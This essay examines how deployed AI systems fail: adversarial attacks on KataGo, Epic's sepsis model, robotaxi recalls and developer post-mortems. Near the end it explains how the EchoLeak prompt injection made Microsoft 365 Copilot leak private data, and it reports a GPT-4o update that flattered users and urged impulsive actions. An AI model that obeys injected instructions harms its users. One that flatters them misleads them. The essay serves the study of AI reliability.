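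One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. In ordinary play, Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo.

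In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives a plausible explanation for why KataGo can misjudge ring-shaped groups. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is probably false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail when a group loops back on itself. Ring-shaped groups are very rare in self-play, so the network learned patterns that suit ordinary groups and applied them to ring-shaped ones, where they don't hold. People make the same mistake at first, but most understand the exception soon after someone explains it.

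Other Go programs have the flaw too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, partly because the adversary still predicted its opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo, but the adversary loses to amateurs and so should win essentially no games against such programs. Humans have used the ring attack more successfully, beating both programs as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt, whose network is not public.

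KataGo had been in public use for about three years when Wang and colleagues found the weakness, and they knew of nobody who had exploited it before. Strong players had studied the program extensively during that time, but they were looking for good moves rather than ways to make it fail.

### Three attempts at a defense

Wu began to retrain KataGo in December 2022. He started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using just 32 visits per move.

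By the rule of three, 50 losses in a row would put the adversary's true win rate below about 6 percent. But that bound applies only to this adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new versions, using about half the computation the original attack had needed, it won 47 percent of games against the same May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used a ring but played slightly differently around it.

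Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defenses. The first, iterated adversarial training, automates the cycle of attack and repair. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second defense was a different type of network. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network like KataGo's, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points, might judge groups too locally. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch until it played at about the level of top professionals.

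The table lists the win rates of ring attacks, each by an adversary trained for the program it faced. The lower of the two figures for December 2023 comes from the researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
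| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates show that every defended program still had a weakness of the same general kind, which a program trained for the purpose could find. They do not fall steadily as the defenses improve, because the adversaries also received different amounts of training, so they are not evidence that KataGo got worse between May and December 2023.

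Tseng and colleagues also found a different flaw in the December 2023 version, which a check for rings alone would have missed. Their "gift" adversary gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. The adversary won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, after training with 6 percent as much computation as KataGo. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

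The nine rounds of attack and repair gave partial protection. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5 percent of the program's training computation. It won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. An attacker with little computation could therefore beat the program at a low visit count, but would have needed more to beat it at a high one. The last adversary in the series, which used 26 percent as much computation as the program it attacked, reached the 42 percent in the table.

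Humans find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to defend against. The retrained networks handled the variants they had seen but failed on others that differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any particular attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so faster ways to find varied attacks might make this kind of defense work.

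The result for the vision transformer shows that convolution can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Even the original adversary, trained only against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The most likely remaining explanation is self-play training, or something about neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues mention that a hybrid of the two designs resisted ring positions better in other researchers' tests but was still vulnerable.

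KataGo's site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei, a service for analyzing Go games, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks that misread complicated fights less often. These are gains in ordinary strength. Neither great strength nor a transformer protected earlier programs, so only a new attack on these networks could show whether they are safer. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it once misjudged, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". Rings can combine with so many other features of a position that the training data is always likely to lack some combination.

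### Average skill and worst-case skill

Suppose ring positions decide 1 in 100,000 of KataGo's ordinary games, and KataGo loses all of those. These losses would be too rare to show up in an ordinary rating, and training that rewards winning would do little to correct the flaw. But an opponent who can bring about a ring in nearly every game would beat KataGo nearly every time, even though the program's average skill has not changed.

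A system's average performance limits how common its failures can be under the conditions tested, but not how bad the rare failures are or how easily an opponent can cause them. It is reasonable to call a system superhuman because it beats every human under normal conditions, but those wins are not evidence that it has no simple weakness.

No program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, so Wang and colleagues knew beforehand that KataGo had weak spots. It was surprising that a far worse player could exploit one so reliably. They caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo was not picked at random from reliable systems, so its flaw can't be used to estimate how many medical or driving systems have a similar one. The flaw does refute the general claim that enough skill makes a system safe from simple attacks.

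### Access, patience and real attackers

Laboratory attacks on a model may exaggerate the danger, because researchers have advantages that a real attacker may lack. Wang and colleagues could submit as many positions as they liked to a Go program that never changed, and their main attack took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit queries, block suspicious accounts and change the model while an attacker is still learning. Most people also have little to gain from beating a Go program.

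They do exaggerate it for some systems, but not for KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo and attack a private copy for as long as they like, and the same is true of every open-weight model. The first attacker also has to put in most of the effort. After Wang and colleagues published their games, other people could learn the ring attack by reading about it and use it against programs whose networks they had never seen. An attacker could also develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, although the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that direct transfer may work only occasionally.

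The objection is stronger for accidents. Ordinary players used KataGo for three years, apparently without noticing the flaw, so it did them almost no harm.

Determined searches have also kept finding inputs that defeat chatbots' safeguards, and prompt injection has worked against released products. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been easier to defend than a chatbot, because a player has only a limited set of legal moves and a program can become more robust without losing ordinary strength. A chatbot has to deal with almost any text, and making it refuse more requests may also make it less useful.

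## Field studies in hospitals and on roads

Field studies examine systems outside the laboratory, where the inputs come from real patients and streets and the users are busy. They can also count failures against a known number of uses, which matters because ten missed diagnoses would be alarming in 100 hospital stays but a very good record in 100,000.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

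Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Epic added a model that repeatedly calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the record and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

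In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals already had. They compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of these hospitalizations.

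Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

The model flagged only 33 percent of the hospitalizations with sepsis, and it wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others, according to figures from the study that Patient Safety Solutions reported. The share of all hospitalizations with an alert was therefore

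0.33 × 7% + 0.17 × 93% ≈ 18%

or nearly 7,000. Only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The hospital's staff would have had to check seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it, and they would still have received no warning for two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic defined it by billing codes, the labels hospitals use to charge for treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model may have been fairly good at predicting which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, which wasn't what doctors needed.

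The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at the hospitals that arguably had the most use for an early warning, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The model may also have relied on what doctors already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had recognized the illness, the AUC fell to about 0.5. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well, but an alarm that depends on the order comes too late to help because doctors already suspect the illness.

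Other outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest is worse than guessing, and the highest is as good as Epic had reported. Some of that spread may come from whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction, since the same model can look good by one method and poor by the other. If a patient receives 200 scores during a stay and only one is high, a patient-level study uses only that score and records one correct warning if the patient develops sepsis. A prediction-level study checks whether sepsis followed each of the 200 scores within a set period, such as a few hours.

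### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study appeared. The first version used the same weights at every hospital. The new one combines many small decision trees, and Epic's software trains it on each hospital's own data. It also defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, a definition that doctors use, instead of billing codes. These changes address two of the suspected causes.

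*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like a large improvement over 0.63, but the patients and the definition of sepsis had also changed. Accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false.

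Even when a model has a good AUC, most of its alerts can be false, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 5 in 100 patients develop it, and a model catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 15 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 40 of the 50 with sepsis and about 142 of the 950 without it, so nearly four in five alerts would be false.

The study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients, and notes that many hospitals adopt such tools without doing so. Local training makes this check more important because two hospitals with version 2 no longer run quite the same model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the other.

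A few studies have measured patient survival, which matters more than AUC. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a competing model, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. The death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower after the hospital introduced it, a relative drop of 17 percent. The study compared outcomes before and after the introduction, so other changes in care may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that sepsis prediction can work, even though the first Epic model failed.

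### Recalls of driverless cars

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, leave a more public record. When a vehicle has a safety defect, US law requires its maker to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that includes the number of vehicles and a chronology. The filing is called a recall even when the cars stay on the road and only receive new software.

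The most serious case involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then pulled toward the curb, as its software required after many kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The designers had not foreseen that moving out of traffic after a crash could be the most dangerous thing to do. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company estimated that a similar collision could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of testing would have had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem.

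Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has filed most of the recent recalls. Its cars hit gates and chains stretched across roadways at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it already knew of the problem and was working on it when the agency opened an investigation in May 2024. It finished installing new software on its cars that December and filed the recall more than four months later. By Waymo's account, the update made such collisions much less likely, which implies that some could still occur.

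The school-bus recall shows how two reasonable features can create a new flaw. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights.

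Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company began updating all 3,067 cars on November 5 and finished on November 17, eight weeks after the first known case.

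On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a safety precaution left Waymo cars standing in intersections and blocking traffic. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked when an occasional light failed, but during the outage many cars sent requests at once and the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that the confirmation rule dated from its early operations. The company then changed the software to take account of widespread outages. Ordinary driving tests would probably have missed the problem, because each car behaved sensibly on its own and the delay came from the number of cars asking for help.

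In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions kept cars away from places likely to flood but did not fix the flaw in the software, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

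### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the school-bus update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on January 12. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating that incident and another that occurred two days later. In November, the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during school travel hours, but Waymo did not agree.

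On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

The update removed one cause of the failure without ending it, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The flawed release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA had nearly a year afterward in which to find incidents. If 12 incidents had occurred in the first two months and 18 in the next twelve, most would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.5. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*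 (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which would be consistent with the problem becoming rarer after further changes.

Freeway construction zones have been even harder for Waymo's cars. On two days in April 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such entries to software that failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, installed new software in June and resumed freeway trips on June 25.

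*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and that three more cars did so on November 9. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", and reports the spokesperson's statement that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, but had no final remedy by the end of November.

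Waymo filed a second recall the same day. Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that a Waymo car had been following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The company had finished updating the software two weeks before it filed.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | First known event | Repair or restriction | What happened next |
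|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: dragging after a collision | 950 | October 2023 | New software, November 2023 | Cruise never resumed driverless service |
| Waymo: gates and chains | 1,212 | December 2022 | New software by December 2024 | Much lower risk, according to Waymo |
| Waymo: stopped school buses | 3,067 | September 2025 | New software by November 2025 | More violations; new federal inquiry |
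| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | April 2026 | Driving limits the same day | Final remedy pending in May 2026 |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 2026 | New software by June 2026 | More entries into closed lanes |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Freeway trips suspended, November 2026 | Final remedy pending |
| Waymo: police hand signals | 4,488 | Not given in the news reports | New software by November 2026 | Too early to tell |

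The dates for gates and chains, and for construction zones, are from the earliest events in the recall reports, so others may have happened earlier.

Waymo already releases its cars in stages, starting with trials on closed courses and then testing in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Those stages did not prevent the freeway incidents, perhaps partly because the fleet has grown. The November recalls covered nearly four times as many cars as the recall over gates. At the same failure rate per car, a problem that would once have appeared monthly would now appear about weekly.

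### Striking failures and ordinary crash rates

News reports cover a car that drives into a construction zone but not the thousands of uneventful trips. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days among Waymo's 4,488 cars come to about one for every 16,000 days of service by a single car, or one every 45 years. Many of the cars may seldom have used freeways, in which case this figure understates how often such incidents happen in freeway driving. The rate per freeway mile would be a better measure, but calculating it requires the mileage.

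BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in late 2025 Waymo put its rate of injury-causing crashes 80 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of serious-injury crashes 91 percent below. Rivers cites a newer company figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. According to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

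These are the company's own numbers, and they depend on how fairly it matched its routes and conditions with those of human drivers. But the claimed advantage is large enough that a moderate error in the comparison would not erase it. The evidence is weaker for deaths, which are so rare that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to assess them.

The recalls are consistent with the crash figures, because a system can crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that few attentive drivers would make. Waymo reported no injuries from the collisions with gates, no collisions from the original school-bus flaw and none from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026.

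A low crash rate doesn't make it harmless for a robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus. No collision was reported in the 24 violations in Austin or the six recorded by Atlanta's schools, but by the rule of three, 30 violations without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 10 percent. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the 2025 recall. That comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make streets safer overall, but it gives a school district little reason to tolerate a known flaw that the operator could remove.

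### Why fleets get repairs sooner

Waymo owns every affected car, keeps records of how each one drives and can install new software across the fleet in less than two weeks. The traffic code also clearly defines many of the cars' failures, such as passing a stopped school bus, and a passer-by can record them with a phone.

Hospitals have few of these advantages. A patient whose sepsis the model missed looks like any other sick patient, and no doctor can tell from one case whether the model performs poorly in general. To find out, someone has to collect thousands of records, choose a definition of sepsis and compare the model's scores with the outcomes. Almost four years passed between the first hospitalizations in Wong and colleagues' study and Epic's release of a second version, which each hospital then had to adopt and train. US hospitals also have no equivalent for this kind of software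 of the recall report, which gives a public chronology of what the maker knew and when.

The contrast holds mainly for the speed of the first repair. Waymo needed about two years to deal with gates and chains, and its faster repairs for school buses and construction zones did not fully work. Outsiders also detected some of the failures. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, but the Austin school district counted the violations that continued after the update.

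### What outsiders can observe

A field study can begin only after people have started to depend on a system. The last hospitalizations in Wong and colleagues' study date from October 2019, but the results appeared in June 2021, and hospitals kept using the model in the meantime. The study covers a single academic medical center. Researchers can usually study only hospitals whose records they are allowed to access, so hospitals without research staff are probably underrepresented in the evidence.

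Even with full access, researchers can underestimate the accuracy of a sepsis alarm that works. If a nurse responds to an alert early enough and the patient recovers before meeting the definition of sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this by running the model without showing its alerts to staff, but then they can't learn how staff would have responded.

The system may also change before the results are available. Kamran and colleagues published their findings on Epic's first model more than a year after Epic released the second. NHTSA's open inquiry concerns a November 2025 repair to how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and Waymo has updated the cars several times since. Even if the agency finds that the repair was inadequate, someone will have to count violations again to learn how the current software behaves.

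## Developers' accounts of failures in released AI models

Developers have records of when they changed a system, which tests it passed before release and what users complained about afterward. Outside researchers rarely see these records. After some failures, developers publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several since 2025. A good post-mortem traces a failure from the change that caused it to the repair.

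### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and some of them used it for deeply personal advice.

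OpenAI updates its ChatGPT models by training them further. The model writes answers to a request, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

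A made-up example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has weight *w* and user approval has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

flattering: 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once *w* falls below two-thirds. If engineers separately test two changes that each lower *w* from 1 to 0.8, the frank answer still scores higher in both tests. Together, the changes lower *w* to 0.6, and training starts to favor flattery.

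OpenAI tested the combined model, and its scores on standard tests of chat, coding and behavior generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so they had little bearing on flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the test scores and the user trial than to the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

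A bigger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because the flattery wasn't rare. The trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the new reward used, so it was unlikely to show that those clicks had become misleading.

The failure was also foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for model behavior discourage flattery, but no test in the release process measured it. This fits Aven's category of failures that other people knew about but the assessors left out, although here those people worked for the same company as the assessors.

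OpenAI monitored the model's first weekend of use, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the flattering model was in wide use for about four days. OpenAI has not said how many people the model affected. The figure of 500 million weekly users is only an upper limit.

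The company then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when measurements looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI's first explanation, published a few days before the full one, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in training. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the second. Without the second explanation, the public would not have learned that testers inside the company had sensed a problem before release.

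### A verbal habit that spread between models

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second failure of the company's reward signals. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The failure was mostly harmless, and OpenAI traced its cause in unusual detail.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT. The increase didn't look alarming, and its cause stayed unknown until GPT-5.4 brought a further increase some months later. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

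To train the Nerdy personality, OpenAI had rewarded a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problems. That explained the Nerdy answers, but as the words became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded habit can spread to other situations, and that training on some of the model's own answers then reinforces it. The experiments on emergent misalignment found a similar spread from narrow training, though with much worse behavior.

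OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still learned the habit of mentioning creatures. To mitigate this in Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning them.

A habit of giving slightly overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way as the mentions of goblins, but it would be harder to detect because nobody could find it by searching for one odd word.

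### Faults in the machinery around Claude

A company can also make a model's answers worse without retraining it. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and every request passes through software that chooses a server, runs the model and selects each word of the answer. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced a month of complaints to three faults in this system.

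The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This initially affected 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the problem much worse, and misrouting peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

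A small share of requests can easily affect a large share of users. If each message has a 0.8 percent chance of going astray, independently of the others, a person who sends 45 messages has a chance of

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

of losing at least one. In reality the messages weren't independent, because once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got a whole run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

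The second fault was a wrong setting introduced on August 25 on servers with Google's chips. It occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they sometimes identified different words as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The flaw sometimes caused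 a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words to return completely wrong results, and only for certain models and workload sizes.

This is the danger that Littlewood and Strigini saw in repairs, and here the earlier repair had also kept a different flaw hidden. The compiler flaw was very hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed its change for the affected models on September 4 and 12 and switched to an exact method, which by then was only slightly slower.

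Before making such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries the changes on a small group. The benchmarks missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and reaches the right answer. The results were also noisy. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and spoils half of those, it lowers a test score by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a typical score of 80 percent, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points, which is more than the fault does.

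Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished installing the fix on its own service and Google's cloud by September 16. The fix for Amazon's cloud was still under way when the post-mortem appeared, though misrouting had never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests there.

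The company said it would use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

About six months later, Claude Code users again complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the product. The API that other companies' software uses to access the models was unaffected.

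On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, answers were slightly worse but came much faster. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. This change was a product decision that the company later regretted, whereas nobody intended the effects of the other two changes.

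The second change contained an ordinary programming bug. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can refer to it in later steps. From March 26, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken earlier steps. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated changes kept the bug from appearing in most of the company's attempts to reproduce it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

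On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing its instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The complaints also led Anthropic to have two of its models review the faulty code, along with related code from other parts of the system. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This single result is weak evidence that newer models may catch some flaws that human reviewers and older models miss.

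Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in 2025, but in 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users reported. Comparing the two years is a little unfair, because the new faults were in a different layer of software. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and introduce risky changes gradually. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the company for silently degrading the product for seven weeks before explaining why. About seven weeks did pass between the first change and the explanation on April 23, but "silently" is too strong for the first change, which Anthropic says it explained in a message inside the product.

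### EchoLeak and prompt injection in a product

None of these failures involved an attacker. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), by contrast, is a prompt-injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's emails and documents.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant material and gives it to a language model together with the question. The model receives both as text and can't reliably distinguish the employee's request from a sentence in an email that looks like one. If the material includes an attacker's email, the model may follow its instructions and put private information from the other documents into a web address on the attacker's server.

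Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Aim Labs, which found it, argued that an outside email should never be able to reach privileged data. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in about a dozen products. By that account, the danger arises whenever one system combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft, but an assistant that can't read outside email or see private documents is much less useful in an office.

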